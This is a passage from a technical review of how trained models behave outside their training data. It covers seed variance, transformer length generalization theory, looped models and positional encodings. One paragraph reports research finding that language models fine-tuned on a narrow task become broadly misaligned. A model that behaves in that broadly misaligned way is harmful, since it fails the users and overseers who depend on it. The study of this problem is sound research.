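Inputs longer than any in training are more clearly outside the support. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on 30 million additions of numbers with 1 to 40 digits, then tested them on numbers with up to 100 digits. They reversed the numbers so that the model produced the units first, and labeled digits in the same place with the same letter, so that 42 + 39 became a4b2 + a3b9 before reversal. They used a positional encoding called FIRE, which adjusts attention by a learned function of the distance between tokens. During training, they also drew position numbers at random from a larger range, so that the positions in longer sums would not be new.

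Of ten training runs with different seeds, the best got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums completely right, while two had accuracy near zero. Yet all ten had almost no training loss and perfect accuracy at the lengths seen in training. Accuracy at unseen lengths also fluctuated during training, so the result depended on when training stopped as well as on the seed.

The ten runs had the same data order but different starting weights. To separate their effects, the researchers combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Accuracy depended on both. It varied considerably between data orders even when the starting weights were the same, but some starting weights gave good results with nearly any order.

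Part of this spread may come from the scoring, which counts a sum as wrong if any digit is wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.98% of digits right would get 98% of 100-digit sums right, while one that gets 99% of digits right would get only 37%. Excluding the two worst runs, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, checked whether all-or-nothing scoring explains the differences. They trained 200 transformers of each size on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did much better. The groups remained when the researchers instead measured the model's highest loss on any digit, which changes smoothly.

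In another experiment, the groups corresponded to different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a string with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as ")(", was outside the support. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Some accepted the new strings because they applied a counting rule, while others applied a nesting rule and rejected them. A smaller group accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket, although these models didn't rely on that rule for familiar strings.

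### Do scale, pretraining or averaging reduce the variation?

Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful addition runs rose gradually with model size. Zhou, Alon and colleagues saw no noticeable fall in variation between runs when they increased model size from 25 million to 268 million parameters, and stronger weight decay helped only slightly. But they usually trained five models per setting, too few to detect a moderate change in the success rate, and they tested 60 digits beyond training, while Zhao and colleagues tested five digits beyond. On a counting task, however, Zhao and colleagues found a range in which wider models succeeded less often.

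Training runs can also differ more from each other when the model is larger. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions. In every training example, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same question as moving the main auxiliary verb. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary is correct. With three layers, most runs scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% but some scored 0%, which shows that each run followed one rule more consistently but that the rule differed between runs.

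The evidence is more encouraging for language models on ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Late in training, different runs of the larger models became more alike, while those of the smallest did not. Runs disagreed more about rare words than common ones, and ended training further apart on rare words than they had started. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 runs from the same family of models. Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs, but agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

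Pretrained models can still behave differently from seed to seed, as experiments with BERT had already shown. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects were identical. Their best model had been pretrained on captioned images and fine-tuned on abstract squiggles. Across five seeds, its median accuracy was above 95% on each of three other kinds of object, but accuracy was much lower with one of the seeds.

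Zhao and colleagues also tested two pretrained language models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They randomized the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into a group that failed to answer in the required format and a group that reached at least chance accuracy. All of the larger model's runs scored around chance or better. Because the training data included the question format, these results are evidence about learning from scarce examples.

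According to *GRAIN* (2026), averaging the outputs of several models is the most reliable way to reduce variation in fine-tuning, but the computation required grows with the number of models. To detect images unlike the training data with less computation, *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) averaged only small networks attached to a shared image model. Across 15 seeds, a single network's error rate ranged from 21% to 28%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Averaging five networks reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points, and averaging twelve reduced it to below 0.2. Merging the weights of several models into one takes less computation to run, but *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) found that merging models fine-tuned with different seeds improved performance only in some cases.

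Averaging can also make the wrong answer more consistent. Suppose 20% of runs learn the right rule and the rest learn the same wrong one. A majority vote among 11 runs would then be right only about 1% of the time. If 60% learned the right rule, the vote would be right about 75% of the time.

### What can one trained model tell us?

A trained model is one draw from the distribution of models that a training method can produce. To learn what the method does outside the support, we need to train several models and report how their behavior is distributed. An average can mislead, since 50% accuracy may mean that half the runs are perfect and half fail completely. The best run shows only what is possible. Even if each run has just a one in five chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 89% of the time.

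A few good training runs don't rule out bad ones. If ten runs all behave well, the share of bad runs could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With 100 good runs, the limit falls to 3%. Training a large language model 100 times would be very expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost.

Someone who deploys a single model can train several, test each outside the support and keep the best, but that model's advantage may not carry over to other inputs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten image classifiers on each of two datasets and tried to prove that small pixel changes could not alter the classifiers' answers. For handwritten digits, accuracy had a standard deviation across models of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images with such a proof had a standard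 deviation of up to 28.9 points. Models that did well on one half of the digit images also did well on the other half. For photographs of frost on Mars, performance on the two halves was only weakly correlated.

Researchers may also be able to tell which rule a model will follow without testing it on new inputs. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) that tracked nesting errors in familiar strings. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Disabling some of these heads made models follow the rule more strongly, so the presence of a head could predict the rule even if the head didn't help implement it. The position of a head may be less informative. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that small language models trained with different seeds improved similarly at interpreting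 ambiguous words, but their important heads were in different layers.

### Which behavior is stable across seeds?

Some behavior outside the support hardly depends on the seed, often because the architecture rules out the alternatives. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, every one-layer transformer failed at twice the training length, whatever its width, although all were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on. None of Li and colleagues' one-layer models learned the nesting rule, and all of those trained with weight decay learned the counting rule. Far enough from the training data, ReLU networks continue in straight lines whatever their seeds, though the slopes can differ.

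Different runs can also share a mistake, so agreement between them is not a sign that they are right. On passive sentences, all 100 copies of BERT almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. They scored at least 99% when it did follow, but between 0% and 4% when it didn't and word overlap suggested that it did, as with "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". In the in-context experiments by Müller and colleagues, the eight best models all made the tilted sine too tall, probably because of a bias in the architecture.

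The training data can also make different runs behave the same way. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used the same question task with 50 seeds and added statements that the model only had to copy. If none of these statements had a clause between the subject and the main verb, all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. If all of them had one, most runs learned the rule, even though no training example required turning such a sentence into a question. The results also depended on the number of different sentence structures. With at least 50, runs reliably learned the correct rule. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the new questions swung during training and differed between seeds. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models applied the rule only to structures they had seen.

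There is some evidence that broader behavior is stable as well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied language models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For one such task, the researchers tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the misalignment was not just bad luck, although they varied the schedule and not the seed.

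## When can a transformer handle inputs longer than any it was trained on?

If no training example is longer than 50 tokens, every longer input lies outside the support, so researchers know it is new without searching the training data for something similar. For tasks such as sorting, they can also generate as many examples as they need, with correct answers, at any length. Much of the work on extrapolation in transformers therefore concerns length generalization, which means correct performance on sequences longer than any seen in training.

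A longer input isn't always harder. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Learning Model Successors*, argue that difficulty may depend on something other than length, such as how deeply brackets are nested or how many objects there are to count. A string that repeats () can run for a thousand characters without any nesting, while ((((())))) reaches a depth of five in ten characters. A model that handles the first kind of string at any length may still fail on deeper nesting.

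### Tasks with short programs

Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, their small language for describing transformer computations, to predict on which tasks transformers would generalize to longer inputs. They conjecture that this is likely when a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution can be written as a short RASP-L program, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only at the training lengths.

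In their counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this at any length by looking up the final number, reading the latest number written, and either stopping or writing the next number. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. The training data included numbers up to 155, so the models had seen all the numbers and only the length was new. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize at all, as the third condition suggests.

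Models also generalized well to longer inputs when sorting a sequence or finding its most common symbol. On the second task, models trained on sequences of up to 10 symbols still had a median accuracy of 50% at length 60, with 52 symbols to choose from. Models could also copy longer sequences if no symbol occurred twice. In that case, the model can search the original sequence for the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows it. If the sequence contains only two different symbols, this search finds many matches, and the model has to keep track of exact positions instead. RASP-L doesn't allow arithmetic on positions, and the models failed to copy longer sequences of this kind.

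The transformers also failed on addition and on parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. Accuracy was no better than chance on examples five or more tokens longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues could not write short RASP-L programs for these tasks, but they had no way to prove that none existed.

### Programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made such proofs possible by using C-RASP, a language with an exact definition. At each position i of a string, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there and count the positions up to i that meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false answers with "and" and "not". This program accepts a string of a's and b's if it contains more a's than b's:

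```
A(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a
B(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b
T(i) := A(i) ≤ B(i)
M(i) := not T(i)
```

A(i) counts the a's through position i, and B(i) counts the b's. T(i) is true if A(i) ≤ B(i). M(i) is the negation of T(i), so it is true when there are more a's than b's so far. The program accepts the string if M is true at the last position. For abaab, the final counts are 3 a's and 2 b's, so T is false, M is true and the program accepts.

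A transformer can do the same with an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. The resulting average contains the share of a's and the share of b's. Comparing these shares gives the same answer as comparing the counts, and the calculation is the same for a string of any length.

Programs can also count positions that are themselves defined by counts. To recognize balanced brackets, a program counts the positions at which closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones. It accepts the string if there are no such positions and the two totals are equal. Chang and Bisk write that transformers can't even fit the training data for this task without special techniques, but Huang and colleagues say that length generalization on it is well documented.

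One version of C-RASP can use positions in limited ways, such as looking at the previous token or at every third token. It still can't do either of two tasks that a machine with two states can do. It can't compute parity, because it can count the 1s but can't test whether the count is even. It also can't determine whether the last symbol other than e in a string is a b, if any number of e's may follow.

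Huang and colleagues used another argument to rule out copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. Suppose Alice sees only the first half of a string, Bob sees only the second, and each half has N symbols. For the kind of transformer their theory covers, Bob can calculate everything that happens in his half if Alice sends him only a fixed number of summaries, such as counts. A count up to N takes about log N bits. But to check whether the two halves are identical, Bob needs all the information in Alice's half, which grows in proportion to N, so the summaries are too small for long enough strings.

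#### A guarantee for an ideal learner

Huang and colleagues' main theorem is that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. For each length n, this learner considers the transformers that give the correct output for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens and picks one that is almost as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the size and precision of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on the distance between far-apart tokens. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct for all inputs of up to n tokens.

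The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. When the training examples are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem doesn't give this length. It also doesn't rule out some success on tasks without a C-RASP program, for instance on inputs twice as long as those in training.

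The predictions matched the behavior of transformers trained in the ordinary way well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four.

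Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. The answer can be hard to guess. For example, the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has a program, but the language built from ab and aabb doesn't. Transformers generalized very differently on the two languages.

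We can see why by treating each a as a step up and each b as a step down. With ab and bbaa, every trip below the starting level reaches level −2 exactly once, so a program can check that the number of trips equals the number of visits to level −2. With ab and aabb, a trip above the starting level may reach level 2 once or not at all, so an invalid trip that reaches it twice can go unnoticed. For example, the invalid string abaababb has two trips and two visits to level 2, just like the valid string aabbaabb.

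For each of 125 regular languages, the researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. On languages with a C-RASP program, accuracy remained almost perfect far beyond the training lengths. On the others, it usually collapsed soon after length 50.

### How long do the training examples need to be?

The guarantee for the ideal learner would be more useful if we knew how long the training examples had to be. Suppose we know the correct rule is a C-RASP program of at most a certain size. The length complexity is the length up to which we need to see examples to tell apart any two different rules within that size limit. The rules "at least 3 a's" and "at least 1,000 a's" differ on the string aaa, but "at least 999 a's" and "at least 1,000 a's" agree on every string with fewer than 999 symbols. If a learner saw the correct answer for every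 string up to the length complexity, it could try all the programs within the size limit, keep one that fits, and be right at every length.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute the length complexity of C-RASP, or even an upper bound on it. This holds even for programs of depth two, which can count positions defined by other counts, as the bracket program does.

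If we had such an upper limit on the length complexity, we could determine whether any given program accepts at least one string, a problem that no algorithm can solve. We would compare the program with one that rejects every string, checking all the strings up to the limit. If the two programs agreed on those, they would agree on every string, so the given program would accept nothing.

But a C-RASP program can represent a polynomial equation in whole numbers so that the program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether such equations have solutions (Hilbert's tenth problem). In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. An algorithm for computing the limit would provide such a method, so no such algorithm can exist.

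In this representation, the value of a variable is the number of times its symbol occurs in the string. For x + y = z, the program checks that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication requires repeated blocks, so 3 · 2 = 6 becomes

xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY,

with spaces added here for readability. The capital letters are extra symbols that help the program compare the blocks. At each y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at each Y it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. Every block must therefore contain three z's or three Z's, and with two y's there are six z's in total. To represent a larger equation, the researchers join several strings of this kind and require each variable to have the same value in all of them.

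For every program size, some training length is sufficient, because there are only finitely many programs of that size. The theorem is therefore consistent with that of Huang and colleagues. But the sufficient length grows with program size faster than any function an algorithm could compute, because the hardest pairs of programs differ only on enormously long strings. So no general formula can give a safe training length from a transformer's size. The theorem doesn't imply that every task needs extremely long examples.

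#### Transformers with fixed precision

The uncomputability result applies to transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input grows, but a real computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. If a head spreads its attention over a very long input, each token's share eventually becomes too small to represent. A transformer with fixed precision can therefore count only up to a threshold, so it can't decide for every input length which of two symbols is more common.

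Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that these weaker transformers do have a computable length complexity, but it is exponential in the size of the model. It can't be much smaller, because a program that accepts strings of exactly n a's needs only about log₂ n bits to write down n. With 20 more bits, it can specify a number about a million times as large, which makes the shortest string it accepts about a million times as long.

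#### Bounds for one and two layers

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) calculates training lengths that are enough for small transformers to be approximately right on longer inputs. The proof compares the trained transformer with one that computes the correct function. For any long input, it constructs a short input that has almost the same effect on both. For example, in a single layer that attends evenly to all tokens, a string of 600,000 a's and 400,000 b's has the same effect as one with six a's and four b's. So if the two transformers nearly agree on all short inputs, they also nearly agree on long ones.

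For one layer with fixed precision, the sufficient length is at most a constant times the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε².

In the first term, p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one. In the second, L measures the size of the weights, s is the number of different tokens, and ε is the allowed error. Attention can depend on a token's position in a cycle of length Δ and on its distance from the current token, up to τ. Halving the error multiplies the second term by four, and doubling the number of tokens multiplies it by 64. The first term can grow much faster. With 16 bits, it rises from 65,536 when γ is 1 to about 4.3 billion when γ is ½. Izzo and colleagues note that much shorter examples may be enough if the model's attention concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens sooner than the bound assumes.

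For a two-layer transformer with unlimited precision, the bound is a measure of complexity divided by ε, raised to a power of at least three. That measure grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

The bound for two layers is consistent with the theorem about programs of depth two because Izzo and colleagues require only approximate agreement between functions that change smoothly. A C-RASP program can accept a string with 500,001 a's and 500,000 b's and reject one with 500,000 of each. The shares of a's in these strings differ by less than one part in a million, so a smooth function gives nearly the same output for both. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also discuss a computable bound that Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 for programs of depth two that can't use constants, as in "at most four more a's than b's". Without constants, these programs can't recognize balanced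 brackets with a limited nesting depth.

In experiments by Izzo and colleagues, the error grew with test input length at first, then leveled off. Longer training examples lowered this final error, while a longer cycle or a larger vocabulary raised it. These effects agree with the direction of the bounds, but the experiments did not test the exponents.

### Long examples or many examples?

All these bounds assume that the learner has access to every short input, but a real training set contains only a sample of them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) therefore studies the length and the number of training examples together. Its results cover transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings.

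The comparison between the trained transformer and the correct one can be described as a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and records whether their outputs have ever differed. The machine can stay in a state but never returns to one it has left, so it changes state at most C times, where C depends on the size of the two transformers and on the alphabet. If the transformers agree on all strings of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. Training examples shorter than C symbols don't guarantee this, however many there are.

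Examples of exactly C symbols are sufficient in principle, but very few of them may be informative. To go through C changes of state in C symbols, a string needs the right symbol at every position. If the alphabet has s symbols and each is equally likely, the probability of this can be as low as 1/s^C, so the required number of examples grows by a factor of s^C. With two symbols and C = 20, this factor is about a million. Their formula gives the following values for longer strings:

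| Length of each example | Factor for the number of examples | Length × factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 21 million |
| 25 | about 490 | about 12,300 |
| 30 | about 20 | about 610 |
| 40 | about 1.8 | about 71 |
| 50 | about 1.06 | about 53 |

The last column is proportional to the total amount of training text. Adding ten symbols to each example reduces the required number of examples about 50,000-fold, so the total falls sharply even though each example is longer. Beyond a length of about 50, nearly all the examples are informative, so lengthening them further doesn't reduce the total.

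Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary gradient-based training on three families of tasks. In one task, the model had to predict whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared so far. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, and it takes about 50 random letters on average to see all 15. They varied the length and number of training strings, then tested each model on strings five times as long as its training strings. In all three families, longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of examples needed, and they often worked better than shorter ones for the same total number of tokens.

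Tasks that required a larger transformer also needed more and longer examples, as the theory predicted. The size of the trained transformer had little effect, although the bounds depend on it. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model. The main practical lesson is that a training set of short examples may be a poor use of a fixed budget.

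### How well does gradient descent match the ideal learner?

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantees for C-RASP apply in the limit to a sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs. In practice, people train one transformer on a sample of inputs up to a fixed length. Gradient descent also doesn't minimize the measure of simplicity that the theorem uses. Huang and colleagues point out that in wide networks, random starting weights tend to keep one part of this measure small, the penalty for attention between distant positions. Implicit bias may therefore partly make up for the lack of explicit minimization, but nobody has proved that it is enough for the guarantees to hold.

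Henry and colleagues use a different ideal learner, the one from the volume account, which draws random weights repeatedly until a set fits the training data. To approximate this in their experiments, they kept only training runs that reached perfect accuracy on that data.

In the addition experiment by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, some runs succeeded and others failed even though only their random seeds differed. Neither theory can explain this, because each makes only one prediction per task.

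The experiments that support C-RASP also relied on favorably selected runs. Huang and colleagues looked for settings that worked well at lengths up to 100, which included inputs longer than those used in training. Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried at least 54 combinations of settings for each language and, among those with perfect accuracy at the training lengths, chose the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then trained from up to 1,000 random starts until five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. For languages with a C-RASP program, these results show that training can find a general solution, but not how often it does. The failures are more informative, because even the best of the selected runs did not generalize.

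In practice, transformers also generalize only to a limited range of longer inputs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers generalized from 50 tokens to 150, or from 40 to 500. They note that accuracy always declines eventually, even when the model is large enough to represent the correct solution, and suggest that a perfect solution may require infeasibly long training examples. That could be true for some tasks, but their theorem concerns the worst case, so it may not explain the decline on a task with a rule as simple as majority's. Zhou and colleagues expected some decline anyway, because optimization is imperfect and computers have limited precision.

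### Written intermediate steps

Some tasks need more consecutive steps as the input grows, but a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. One solution is to let the model write down intermediate results and reread them when it produces the next token, so that each step needs only a short program. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained models to compute parity by writing a plus or minus sign after each 1 to show whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. They also labeled each bit so the model could find its place. Most runs solved 50-bit strings perfectly once the training examples were longer than about 35 bits.

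Written steps help a transformer with longer inputs only if the steps are simple enough for it to produce. When Zhou and colleagues added written steps to the task of finding the most common symbol, accuracy on longer inputs fell because producing the steps required a more complicated program than the original task.

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, used networks of linked calculations to test models that write out their steps. Some variables had given values, and the model had to calculate all the others by adding, subtracting and multiplying, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right. Models trained on networks of up to 32 variables did well on networks within that range, but their accuracy fell quickly on larger ones.

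### Looped transformers

Another solution is to run the same layers several times, which adds computation steps without adding weights. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), training with more loops allowed models to learn longer chains of reasoning, and varying the number of loops helped further. One model learned chains of 20, 21 and 22 links with more than 90% accuracy, and each additional link took fewer than 8,000 extra training steps. These lengths were in the training data, so the result does not show that the model can extrapolate to longer chains.

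*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined how two kinds of looped transformer extrapolate and why they eventually fail. In the main task, the input named a starting point and a series of relations, and the model had to follow the relations one by one to reach the answer. For example, the answer to "Anna, mother, employer" is the employer of Anna's mother. The longest training inputs had 11 relations (12 tokens).

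One model kept its current result in a fixed place and updated it with each loop, while its attention moved along the list of relations. On inputs of 15 tokens, the researchers could read off the correct intermediate result every time. On inputs of 30 tokens, the model applied the next relation correctly only 5.5% of the time for relations 12 to 19. When the researchers replaced its stored result with the one from the same point in a run on only the first 20 tokens, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The model could therefore still find and apply the relations, but the additional tokens had corrupted its stored result.

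The other model passed its results from token to token along the sequence. For inputs with 29 relations, the highest probability it gave to the correct intermediate result fell from 0.98 at step 5 to 0.71 at step 16. The model could also lose the ability to use a result that researchers could still read from it. After extra loops, they could identify one such result 97% of the time, but the model's score for the next step had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04.

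Neither model was good at recovering from mistakes, so even a small error rate per step matters in a long chain. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and no later step repairs an error, a chain of 11 steps is fully correct 90% of the time, a chain of 30 steps 74% of the time, and a chain of 300 steps 5% of the time.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed all the intended steps. Another task was to repeatedly multiply a value by a given number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number M. If M is 50 and the next multiplier is 25, all that matters about the current value is whether it is even or odd. Liang and colleagues found that models could give correct answers on longer inputs with M = 50, although many early intermediate values were hard to detect inside the network. If M is prime, multiplying by any number that isn't a multiple of M loses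 no information, so this shortcut is unavailable. The first model generalized for all five composite values of M they tried, but for only one of the three primes.

Altabaa and colleagues combined loops with measures that can prevent gradual corruption. They supervised the intermediate results during training, converted the model's internal state into discrete symbols after each loop, and trained the model to correct errors. The conversion removes small deviations before they can build up. The model was perfect on networks of linked calculations several times larger than those in training, and the tests went up to 128 variables. But the designers had to know the correct intermediate results, which is a much stronger requirement than knowing the final answers.

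### Training on the model's own solutions

A model can also produce its own longer training examples. If a transformer trained on problems with up to 20 tokens still solves most problems with 22, its solutions to those can become training data for the next round, which may extend its range to 24 tokens, and so on. Izzo and colleagues include this kind of self-improvement, citing a 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues, in their list of training methods meant to improve length generalization.

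Each round moves the edge of the support outward, so the model never has to extrapolate far at once. But in the next round, the model also learns from any wrong solutions. If each round made 1% of the still-correct solutions wrong, about a third would be wrong after 40 rounds. The method therefore needs a way to detect and remove mistakes at lengths where nobody has supplied the answers.

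## How do positional encodings affect behavior at unseen lengths?

When an input is longer than the training window, some of its tokens have positions, or distances from one another, that never occurred in training. The model also divides attention among more tokens than it did in training. The positional encoding determines how the model represents the new positions and affects how well attention works with the additional tokens.

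To compute attention, the model gives each token two vectors, a query and a key. The score between two tokens is the inner product of one token's query and the other's key. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1. A designer can add position information to the tokens, to the queries and keys, or to the scores.

### Marking absolute positions

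The simplest method is to learn one vector for each position and add it to the token there. If no training input has more than 512 tokens, position 513 has no trained vector, and Henry and colleagues call such encodings inherently undefined beyond the training lengths. Reserving extra vectors in advance doesn't help. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) prove in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that vectors beyond the training window get no gradient, so they keep their random starting values or, with weight decay, shrink to zero. The second weight in the earlier two-weight model behaved the same way, because its input was always zero in training.

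Singh and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to copy the token just before the last one, using sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With learned position vectors, accuracy dropped from 100% to about 7% on longer sequences, where chance is 5%. The head kept attending to a fixed position inside the training range. Stretching the table of vectors over the longer sequence, or reusing the last trained vector, left accuracy at chance.

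The original 2017 transformer used sinusoidal encodings. As Li (2025) explains in *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models*, entries 2i and 2i + 1 of the vector for position p are the sine and cosine of p / 10000^(2i/d), where d is the number of entries in the vector. This formula gives a vector for every position, but the rest of the network has only learned to use the vectors that occurred in training. According to Singh and colleagues, accuracy still declines at unseen lengths, though more gently than with learned vectors.

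Developers can also change training so that fewer positions are new to the model at longer lengths. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) drew position values at random from a continuous range during training, which improved performance at unseen lengths (*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*). The best addition models described earlier also used randomly drawn positions in training.

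### Marking distances

Many encodings represent only the distance between two tokens. T5, a Google language model, groups distances into ranges called buckets and adds a learned number to the attention score depending on the bucket. The buckets get wider with distance, and the last one has no upper limit. In one version with 32 buckets, all distances above 128 tokens share the last bucket, so a token 200,000 places away gets the same adjustment as one 200 places away. Every distance therefore falls in a bucket with a learned number, but the model can't use that number to tell distant tokens apart.

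ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts m · d from the score of a token at distance d, where the slope m is fixed in advance and differs between attention heads. Li argues that ALiBi extrapolates because the same formula applies at any distance, but the resulting penalty may not be useful. In the copying experiment, a model using ALiBi copied the token one place back with 97% accuracy at three times the training length. It scored only 11% to 13% when it had to copy the token two places back, because the penalty always favors the nearer token.

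After exponentiation, the penalty multiplies a token's share of attention by e^(−md), where m is the head's slope and d is the token's distance. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) points out that this factor soon becomes so small that computers round it to zero. BLOOM, an open language model, has 16 heads in each layer. In the steepest, m is about 0.71, so the penalty at 124 tokens is about 88, and e^(−88) is already below the normal range of common number formats. The flattest head reaches this point at 22,358 tokens. The paper calculates that for a token at position 2,048, about 36% of the weights in such a layer would be zero. The zeros it measured in three pretrained models closely followed the predicted pattern.

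The rounding seems to do little harm. When Schröder and colleagues limited the penalty so that it could no longer push weights to zero, performance on ordinary benchmarks and retrieval did not change measurably. Weights that small contribute almost nothing anyway. Weakening the penalty at long distances did help. Replacing the distance d with ln(d + 1) changes the factor e^(−md) to (d + 1)^(−m). For m = 1 and a distance of 1,000 tokens, the factor becomes about 1/1,000 instead of e^(−1000).

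They tested this in models with 148 million parameters and a training window of 2,048 tokens. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must find a fact planted in a long text. Switching to logarithmic distances and adjusting the slopes to match raised the average score beyond the training window from 0.13 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect, although the score varied considerably between seeds. Switching to logarithmic distances without adjusting the slopes lowered it to 0.06.

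### Rotations

Most recent language models with openly available weights use rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. If two tokens both move ten places along, corresponding pairs in their queries and keys rotate by the same additional angle, so the attention score between the tokens stays the same. The score therefore depends on the tokens' content and the distance between them, but not on their absolute positions.

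The pairs rotate at different speeds. In the standard formula, given in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (Huo and Li, 2026), pair i turns by Θ^(−2i/d) radians per token, where d is the number of dimensions, Θ is a constant called the base, and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. With 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns by 1 radian per token and completes a full turn about every six tokens. The slowest turns by about 0.000115 radians per token and would need more than 54,000 tokens for a full turn.

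Over a training window of 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair turns by about 0.95 radians. Over 16,384 tokens it turns by about 1.9 radians, so half of those angles are new. The fast pairs go through all their angles many times within the training window, but 14 of the 64 pairs don't complete a single turn. *RoVE* (2026) identifies pairs like these 14 as the main source of extrapolation errors.

A new angle can reverse a pair's effect on the score. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes a model with learned rotation speeds in which the most influential group of pairs has a wavelength about 2.2 times the length of the training window. The group's contribution to the score is negative or close to zero within the window, but becomes positive at greater distances and raises the scores of distant tokens.

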